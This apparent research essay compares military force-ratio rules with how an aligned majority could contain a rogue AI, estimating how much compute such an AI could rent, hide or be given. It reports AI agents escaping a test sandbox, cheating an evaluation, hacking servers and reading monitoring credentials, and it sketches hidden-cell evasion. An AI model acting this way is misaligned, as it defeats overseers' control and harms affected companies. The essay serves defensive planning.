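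The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts that Epstein supported his criticism with the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, Dupuy defended them, and the editors then closed the debate. The data covered 598 battles from 1600 to 1973. Attackers had at least three times the defender's numbers in only 106 of the battles, and won 74 percent of those. They also won about 60 percent of the battles in which the ratio of attackers to defenders was between 1:1.5 and 3:1.

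These figures show that attackers do not generally need a three-to-one advantage. They are weaker evidence against the narrower rule that Davis thinks Mearsheimer had in mind, because they mix prepared defences with hasty ones and good armies with bad ones. People were still citing the three-to-one rule when Russia invaded Ukraine. In Low (2022), Mearsheimer guesses that most military tacticians think an attacker needs roughly three to one to break through, and says that the Russians had "badly miscalculated".

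### How well numbers predict the winner

The Dupuy Institute has since tested the army's version on two other datasets: 243 battles between 1600 and 1900, and 672 division-level engagements between 1904 and 1991. The number of cases is in brackets.

| Attackers per defender | Attacker won, 1600–1900 | Attacker won, 1904–1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 54% (13) | 18% (11) |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 54% (81) | 42% (77) |
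| 1 to 1.49 | 56% (71) | 55% (150) |
| 1.5 to 1.99 | 63% (38) | 59% (123) |
| 2 to 2.49 | 50% (16) | 71% (56) |
| 2.5 to 2.99 | 57% (7) | 83% (53) |
| 3 to 3.49 | 100% (5) | 69% (48) |
| 3.5 to 3.99 | 0% (2) | 77% (30) |
| 4 to 5.9 | 75% (4) | 65% (66) |
| 6 or more | 67% (6) | 95% (39) |

Numerical advantage hardly predicts the winner in the older battles, but it does in the modern ones. Even there, three to one is not a threshold, and attackers win more than half the time once they slightly outnumber the defenders.

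The modern figures also give a crude estimate of *m*, the decisiveness of a contest. Attackers with 0.5 to 1 times the defender's numbers won 42 percent of the time, and those with 6 to 8 times the defender's numbers won 88 percent. The odds of winning rose about tenfold while the force ratio rose about ninefold, which makes *m* roughly 1. This is within the range from the board games. However, the rows between these two are so uneven that other pairs of rows would give quite different values.

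The true effect of numbers is probably larger than this, because commanders choose their battles. Dupuy pointed out that a battle usually happens only if both sides think they have a chance. A general who attacks while outnumbered often has better troops or the benefit of surprise, which Dupuy thought could multiply a force's strength by 1.5 to 2.5. Most attacks that would have failed for lack of numbers never took place, so they are missing from the tables.

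Differences in skill further weaken the link between force ratio and outcome. At Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attacks with 1.2 to 1.9 times the Soviet numbers failed 6 percent of the time, by the Dupuy Institute's count. Soviet attacks with 1.2 to 1.65 times the German numbers failed half the time. In the Arab–Israeli wars, outnumbered attackers won 76 percent of their 17 attacks, and Israel was the attacker in 16 of them.

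The rule is no better at predicting losses. Different versions imply that an attacker with a threefold advantage should lose three times as many soldiers as the defender, the same number, or a third as many. The Dupuy Institute compared all three with 628 modern engagements and found no support for any of them.

### Biddle on how armies use their forces

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that how armies use their forces explains victory better than numbers or technology. Good attackers spread out, use cover, suppress the enemy with covering fire and advance in small groups. Good defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary, Biddle complained that the existing theories of victory were all plausible but lacked solid evidence.

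He tested his theory partly on battles where the other theories should have done well. In July 1944, British armoured divisions near Caen had far more tanks than the Germans and massive air support, but they failed to break through a deep defence. In March 1918, the German army broke through British lines on the Western Front, where years of attacks by both sides had gained little. The Germans had no great advantage in numbers or technology, but their infantry tactics were much better than those of earlier attackers.

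A few chosen battles can show that a large numerical advantage can be wasted, but not how many extra soldiers good tactics are worth. The contrast between the German and Soviet attacks of 1943 fits the same explanation. For AI, the closest parallel may be AISI's hardest network, which only the newer generation of OpenAI's models could break into.

### Ten per insurgent or twenty per thousand

An insurgency is closer to the case of a rogue AI hidden on rented servers, because the stronger side has to find its enemy before it can fight. By the older rule, a government needs about ten soldiers for every insurgent. Richard Clutterbuck, a British officer who wrote about the war in Malaya, called such ratios a "dangerous illusion" in 1966.

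*Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995) used that remark to introduce a different rule. Most of a government's forces protect people and cut the insurgents off from them, so the number required depends on the size of the population. In a country of five million people with 2,000 insurgents, ten soldiers per insurgent comes to 20,000 soldiers, while twenty per thousand residents comes to 100,000. Doubling the number of insurgents would double the first figure but leave the second unchanged.

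The twenty comes from two British campaigns. In Malaya in 1952, about 111,000 full-time soldiers and police guarded 5.5 million people. In Northern Ireland, about 32,000 guarded 1.6 million for more than 25 years. Other operations used far fewer:

| Operation | Security forces per thousand people |
|---|---|
| US police zone in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab | 5.7 |
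| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 |
| Northern Ireland | 20 |

Even the Malayan figure depends on which forces are counted. Adding the part-time Home Guard, which had 210,000 members in 1953, would raise it to about 58. Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and never said twenty was a requirement. He also warned that deploying enough troops doesn't guarantee success.

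Twenty soldiers and police per thousand residents became a rule during the American war in Iraq. The counterinsurgency manual that the US Army and Marine Corps issued in 2006 recommended measuring troops against population and rejected any fixed ratio of troops to insurgents. It described twenty per thousand as a commonly cited minimum but warned that the right figure depends on the situation. For a country of 25 million people, that minimum is half a million soldiers and police.

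Jeffrey Friedman's 2011 study of 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War found that governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better. It found no threshold above which success became reliable, either at twenty troops per thousand inhabitants or at any other recommended level. Researchers disagree about whether troop density matters at all. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) lists three large studies, including Friedman's, that reported a meaningful link between density and outcome, and three that didn't.

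The older rule, which Clutterbuck scorned, has some support in the Dupuy Institute's data on 83 insurgencies, where governments nearly always won when they had more than ten soldiers per insurgent. But a government can reach that ratio because it has a large army or because few people have joined the rebellion. In the second case, the high ratio is partly a result of winning. Woodford (2016) concludes in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* that recent research generally finds some benefit from manpower, but that a lack of attention and money has held back work on the question.

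One analysis published by the U.S. Army found that a government needs more forces as an insurgency intensifies, and fewer when a larger share of them comes from the country itself. Local police speak the language and know who lives where, so each one can do work that would take several foreign soldiers.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru show that fixed force ratios don't hold everywhere. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby.

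Daniel Kokotajlo used these cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, to argue that a tiny force can take over a large society if it has moderately better technology and more experience of war and diplomacy. An AI with only a very small share of the world's resources might then be able to do the same without being vastly more capable than everyone else.

One objection is that most of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs were not Spanish. Tens of thousands of fighters from Tlaxcala and other local states that hated Aztec rule joined the final siege. An army of 900 Spaniards and 50,000 allies would have been less than 2 percent Spanish. Pizarro also had local allies, and he arrived just as a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother was ending.

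Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor and much of the population. An epidemic had probably also killed the previous Inca ruler, whose death set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

Kokotajlo's third case is meant to address the role of disease. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 without help from any comparable epidemic. But these were trading ports that a navy could reach and supply, so they are weaker evidence about taking over an empire. The point about allies weakens Kokotajlo's argument less, because the Spaniards ended up ruling those allies. It still changes the lesson, because Cortés won by taking charge of a large coalition and needed a divided society to do it.

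The cases are also famous because they succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same weapons as Cortés, and four of them survived to reach Mexico. The conquests therefore show that a tiny force can win, but they provide little evidence of how often that happens.

A side's initial share of compute can be much smaller than the share it later commands. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1 percent and persuades the owners of another 30 percent to work with it, as Agent-4 tries to do when it offers its help to several dozen governments. The majority's advantage falls from 99:1 to about 2.2:1 without any attack. The majority could guard against this by giving those owners less reason to defect, which extra chips alone wouldn't do.

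### What carries over to AI populations

Quinlivan's main idea is that the force needed depends on how many people it must protect, and very little on the number of guerrillas. This fits a search for rogue copies of an AI well. Suppose the aligned side has to watch 100 million servers, and one AI agent can watch 1,000 of them. It then needs 100,000 agents, or about 5,000 H100s at 20 agents per chip, whether the servers hide 100 rogue copies or 10,000. If each agent can watch only ten servers, it needs 500,000 chips. The number of chips needed doesn't depend on the size of the aligned side's compute lead over the rogue AI.

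A majority would probably have more than enough compute for the less demanding version. Getting permission would be harder, because most of those servers belong to companies that don't want an outside AI inspecting them. Their cooperation matters much as the population's support does in an insurgency. A cloud company that reports a suspicious customer may save thousands of agents a search, but a rogue AI could hide with a company that doesn't check its customers. Heavy-handed searches might make companies less willing to help. India's campaign in Punjab, notorious for disappearances and summary executions, still needed a large force.

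Concentrating force in one place also helps an AI attacker, though perhaps less than it helps an army. Davis found that massing troops in one sector helps only if the battle there ends before the defender can respond. A defender that can break off the fight and regroup loses much less. Companies can do something similar by disconnecting a network from the internet, if they notice the attack in time and can tolerate the shutdown.

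The protection that terrain gives whoever holds it doesn't carry over directly to servers. A server's owner can harden it in advance, but an attacker who finds one flaw may get past all of that preparation at once. Morale also differs, because armies usually retreat or surrender long before they have lost everyone, so historical ratios mostly reflect how much pressure makes people give up. A rogue AI might carry on until its last copy was gone, or it might surrender early if it cared more about something else.

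Armies also need months or years to recruit and train replacements, which keeps a force ratio fairly stable during a battle. A side with spare chips can start more copies of its AI in minutes, so a measured ratio may be wrong a day later. Soldiers also need rest, whereas AI agents can stand guard continuously. Quinlivan calculates that if a fifth of an army's units serve six-month tours at any time, each unit gets two years between tours. Such an army needs five units for every one in the field.

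Numbers might predict the winner better in a conflict between AIs than they did between armies, provided both sides run copies of the same model. Much of the scatter in the battle data comes from differences in training and leadership, and most of those differences would disappear. But if one side has a much better model, the historical record suggests that counting copies would be as misleading as counting soldiers was on the Eastern Front.

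### Testing the rules on simulated networks

Studying more old battles is unlikely to settle whether any force ratio applies to AI. But historians could reduce the bias that comes from commanders choosing their fights by collecting records of attacks that generals planned and then called off for lack of troops.

Researchers could test the two counterinsurgency rules against each other on AI populations. They could hide ten rogue copies among 1,000 simulated servers and measure how many defending agents it takes to remove them all within a week. They could then repeat the test with ten copies among 100,000 servers, and again with 1,000 copies among 1,000 servers. If the number of defenders needed rises mainly with the number of servers, the aligned side should plan around how many servers it has to protect. If it rises mainly with the number of copies, the ratio of defenders to rogue copies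 would be more useful.

The same tests should vary how much help the defenders get. The simulated server owners could report odd behaviour in some runs, and ignore it or refuse searches in others. If the results differed greatly between those runs, no single ratio would be safe to plan on, even for one model and one kind of network.

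## How much compute a rogue AI could obtain and keep

The lead defenders need, whether ten to one or a thousand to one, matters less if a rogue AI can get only a small fraction of the world's chips. On rough assumptions, a rogue AI without powerful backers might collect about 15,000 chips, well under 0.1 percent of the total. If a large company or several governments hosted it, it might hold 1 or 2 percent.

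### The world's chips and who holds them

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because new chips take time to install. Nobody seems to have published a total for late 2026, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total is now about 50 million, so 1 percent is about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

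That total is only approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated AI chips from five large designers, doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, and rates each chip by its theoretical top speed. A newer Epoch AI index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, rose 4.6-fold over the same year. New chips are therefore better at running agents than their raw speed suggests, and a rogue AI limited to older chips would have an even smaller share of the capacity for running agents.

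Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, which leaves about 24 percent for everyone else. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72 percent is located in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

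This concentration helps defenders, because five companies could shut a rogue AI out of most of the world's chips. It also means an AI could gain a lot by taking over one large user from the inside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, mostly rented. If 16 million were running at the time, OpenAI's share was about 11 percent, far more than a rogue AI seems likely to collect from outside.

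### Renting chips

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. That is roughly $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which would bring the cost to $2.60 an hour, or $23,000 a year. A small customer would probably pay more.

At that price, the $2.7 million that the 2010 spam botnet earned its owners would have paid for about 120 chips for a year. The $9.2 billion that Anderson and colleagues estimated for the world's payment card fraud in their 2012 study would pay for about 400,000 chips, or 0.8 percent of the total. A rogue AI would need about $57 billion a year to rent 5 percent. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 was about $50 billion.

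The chips also have to be available. Supply was so tight in 2026 that Anthropic agreed to rent a competitor's entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If an unknown customer asked for that many, the provider's sales staff would notice long before its security staff did.

### Buying and hiding them

A rogue AI could also have people buy chips for it. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and use a lot of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 50 H100s would need about 55 kilowatts, which an office building might be able to supply, while 5,000 would need about 5.5 megawatts, about as much as 4,300 American homes use.

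Many small sites would be easier to hide than one big one, but each has to be large enough to run the model. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 35 H100s, 50 chips per site is close to the minimum. A hundred such sites would hold 5,000 chips, or 0.01 percent of the world's total.

### Why a million laptops are worth so little

If a leading AI model went rogue, it would be too big to spread well through ordinary computers the way a virus does. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 terabytes of parameters would fill the memory of 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

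Those laptops would have to pass intermediate results from one to the next for every token. If each step across the internet takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes more than five seconds, while a worker in a data centre might produce 50 tokens a second. The laptops could process several tokens at once, each working on a different one, but their connections limit how many. If each laptop must send 32 kilobytes per token and can upload 20 megabits a second, the whole group produces at most 78 tokens a second.

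If every laptop stayed on, a million of them would form about 5,700 such groups and produce about 450,000 tokens a second. Roughly 450 H100s running a model with 100 billion active parameters would produce the same amount.

A single gaming computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory can hold a model with about 24 billion parameters at 8-bit precision, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has. Models that small can be useful for sending spam or guessing passwords, but would be poor at outwitting defenders who use the best models. Hijacked servers in AI data centres would be far more valuable to a rogue AI, though their owners watch them more closely.

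### Smuggled chips and willing hosts

A rogue AI might also obtain chips that governments have lost track of. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024, though the estimate is significantly uncertain. That was up to 1.5 percent of the world's compute at the time, but would be 0.2 percent now. Smuggling continued in 2025, with reports of shipments worth several billion dollars.

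The smuggled chips went to buyers who wanted to use them, so a rogue AI would have to outbid those buyers or rent from them. The smuggling estimate is useful mainly as evidence that very large numbers of chips can be sold without appearing in official records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China.

A willing host could provide more compute than all the other sources combined. A single data centre the size of the one Anthropic rented would give a rogue AI 0.6 percent of the world's compute. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

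Governments could give a rogue AI chips and protect it from the police, but few have many chips. Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18 percent of the world's compute. If governments that controlled a tenth of this took the AI's side, it would gain about 1.8 percent of the world's compute, or 900,000 H100-equivalents. Much of the compute in those countries belongs to American companies, which could try to disable it remotely.

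| Source, with the assumption behind the figure | H100-equivalents | Share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Renting with the 2010 botnet's income | 120 | 0.0002% |
| Hijacking a million laptops | 450 | 0.001% |
| Hiding 50 chips at each of 100 sites | 5,000 | 0.01% |
| Acquiring a tenth of the chips smuggled to China in 2024 | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Using one very large data centre with its owner's consent | 300,000 | 0.6% |
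| Renting with the proceeds of all payment card fraud | 400,000 | 0.8% |
| Winning over governments with a tenth of the compute outside the US and China | 900,000 | 1.8% |

The first four rows add up to about 15,600 chips, or 0.03 percent of the total, so everyone else would have about 3,200 times as many. Any of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even ten times as many chips would be only 0.3 percent.

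The number of AI workers a rogue AI could run is less reassuring than its share of the world's compute. At 20 workers per chip, 15,600 chips could run about 310,000 workers, though chips scattered across sites would each run fewer. But if the world's total compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the same chips would make up only about 0.01 percent of it after one year.

### Can defenders block the purchases?

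Safety researchers have argued online about how hard it would be to cut a rogue AI off from chips. Some expect defenders to struggle to stop an AI from making money through crime, but to stop it fairly easily from spending that money on compute. A bigger operation is also easier to find. A rogue AI would have far less compute than the leading developers unless they slowed down a great deal, and a world that could agree on such a slowdown could probably agree to restrict rogue AIs too.

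The other side doubts that defenders could shut down every rogue AI. Many chips are already in private hands, some rental companies barely check their customers, and one participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without showing identification. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. An AI could also split itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, as insurgents and criminal hackers do.

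The sceptics of a complete shutdown still expected the world to be able to deny rogue AIs most of the chip supply, and thought the AIs' position would worsen as companies handled new chips more carefully. They didn't claim that rogue AIs could hold 5 percent of all chips, or that they could take over with what they had.

The two sides mostly agree about how large a rogue AI could grow but disagree about whether anyone could get rid of it. Much depends on whether finding one cell leads defenders to the rest. Suppose a rogue AI has 100 cells, each with six rented machines, and every rental carries a 1 percent chance of exposure. The chance that all 600 rentals go unnoticed is about 0.2 percent, so the operation would almost certainly fail if one discovery exposed every cell. If each discovery exposed only its own cell, about 94 of the 100 would survive.

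Copies of one model would probably set up their cells in similar ways, so finding one cell would help investigators find others. An AI that knew this could vary its methods, but it would have to do so without the cells communicating too often.

### Tests of replication skills

The amount of compute a rogue AI could obtain matters only if the AI can copy itself and stay running without help. AISI tests the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks that cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining compute, copying the model onto that compute, and keeping access to it.

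The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

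If an AI has to get through four stages and has a 60 percent chance at each, it succeeds 13 percent of the time. But five independent attempts would give it about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would be harder than the tests, because the AI would have to avoid detection throughout.

The 2025 replication scores are surely out of date. Since then, models have gone from failing AISI's simulated company network to completing it repeatedly, which takes some of the same skills as keeping access to a machine. No newer scores seem to be public. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could gain a foothold, since none of the published results measure how many chips it could gather.

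### What escaped in 2026

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they had to break out of a test environment that was meant to have no internet access. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. They weren't trying to accumulate chips.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool.

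The 41 servers would have held only 328 chips, or 0.0007 percent of the world's total, even if each had contained eight H100s, which is unlikely. The monitoring credentials are more worrying, because an AI that can interfere with the system meant to detect it may be able to keep a small foothold for much longer. OpenAI also had warning signs weeks before the breach, so a company can have the evidence and still fail to act in time.

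In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. These cases make it hard to argue that current models lack the skill to get onto other people's machines. They are weaker evidence that a model could stay there, because all three companies eventually found out, and because a model pursuing a test score has little reason to hide for months.

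### Last-resort countermeasures

The least disruptive way to remove a rogue AI is for cloud companies to close its accounts and for owners to wipe the machines it has hijacked. If that fails, governments might consider much more drastic measures. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options for use against an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He chose options that one country could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone.

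One way to disable a rogue AI's compute is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids over a wide area. This would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, and another nuclear state might mistake the launch for an attack. A rogue AI with copies on several continents could lose most of them and survive.

Shutting down the global internet is less violent but still extremely costly. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, or about $300 billion a day. If a shutdown stopped a third of it, each day would cost about $100 billion. The 15,600 chips in the example would cost under $500 million to buy at $30,000 each. If governments knew which chips to seize, they could compensate the owners for about half a percent of the cost of a one-day shutdown.

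A network shutdown would stop the million laptops from working together and cut the AI off from rented servers, but a site with 50 chips and a complete copy of the model could keep working and wait for the network to return. Defenders, meanwhile, would have lost their own means of sharing information.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI, much as LeCun proposed. This could be more precise, but the tools would have to act on computers whose owners hadn't agreed to it. If they searched 100 million servers and wrongly disabled one in a thousand, they would disable 100,000 servers that the rogue AI wasn't using. The tools could also get out of control.

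*No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) summarizes Vermeer's findings that none of the three measures is reliable and that all could cause catastrophic collateral damage. A government would therefore hesitate to use them against an AI that held 0.03 percent of compute and had so far committed only fraud. By the time the threat clearly justified them, the AI might have prepared for them.

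### Registries and detection drills

A registry of AI chips would make the estimates in the table much less speculative. It would record who owns each chip and where it is, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 0.1 percent of registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.01 percent were missing, they would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance, still a tiny fraction of the total.

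A chip registry wouldn't show what each chip is being used for. If a rogue AI rented chips from an honest company under a false name, the registry would still be accurate, so cloud companies would also have to check their customers. Chips sold before the registry began might never appear in it.

Governments also need to know how quickly anyone would notice a rogue AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises put participants in the place of senior American officials facing a global cyberattack. In one scenario, participants learned about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. They badly needed to know who was behind the attack, because the answer shaped how other countries would respond. But the organisers had decided in advance when to tell them, so the exercise couldn't measure how long a real investigation would take.

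A more informative drill would hide harmless test agents on real rented servers, with the agreement of senior managers at the cloud companies but without warning their security teams. Some operations would use 10 chips, others 100 or 1,000, and some would split their chips among separate cells. The organisers would record how many days each operation went unnoticed and how often finding one cell led to the others. If the security teams found 1,000 chips within days and 10 chips only after months, defenders could expect to keep rogue AIs small but not to eliminate them. If 1,000 chips also went unnoticed for months, the estimate of 0.03 percent would be too optimistic.
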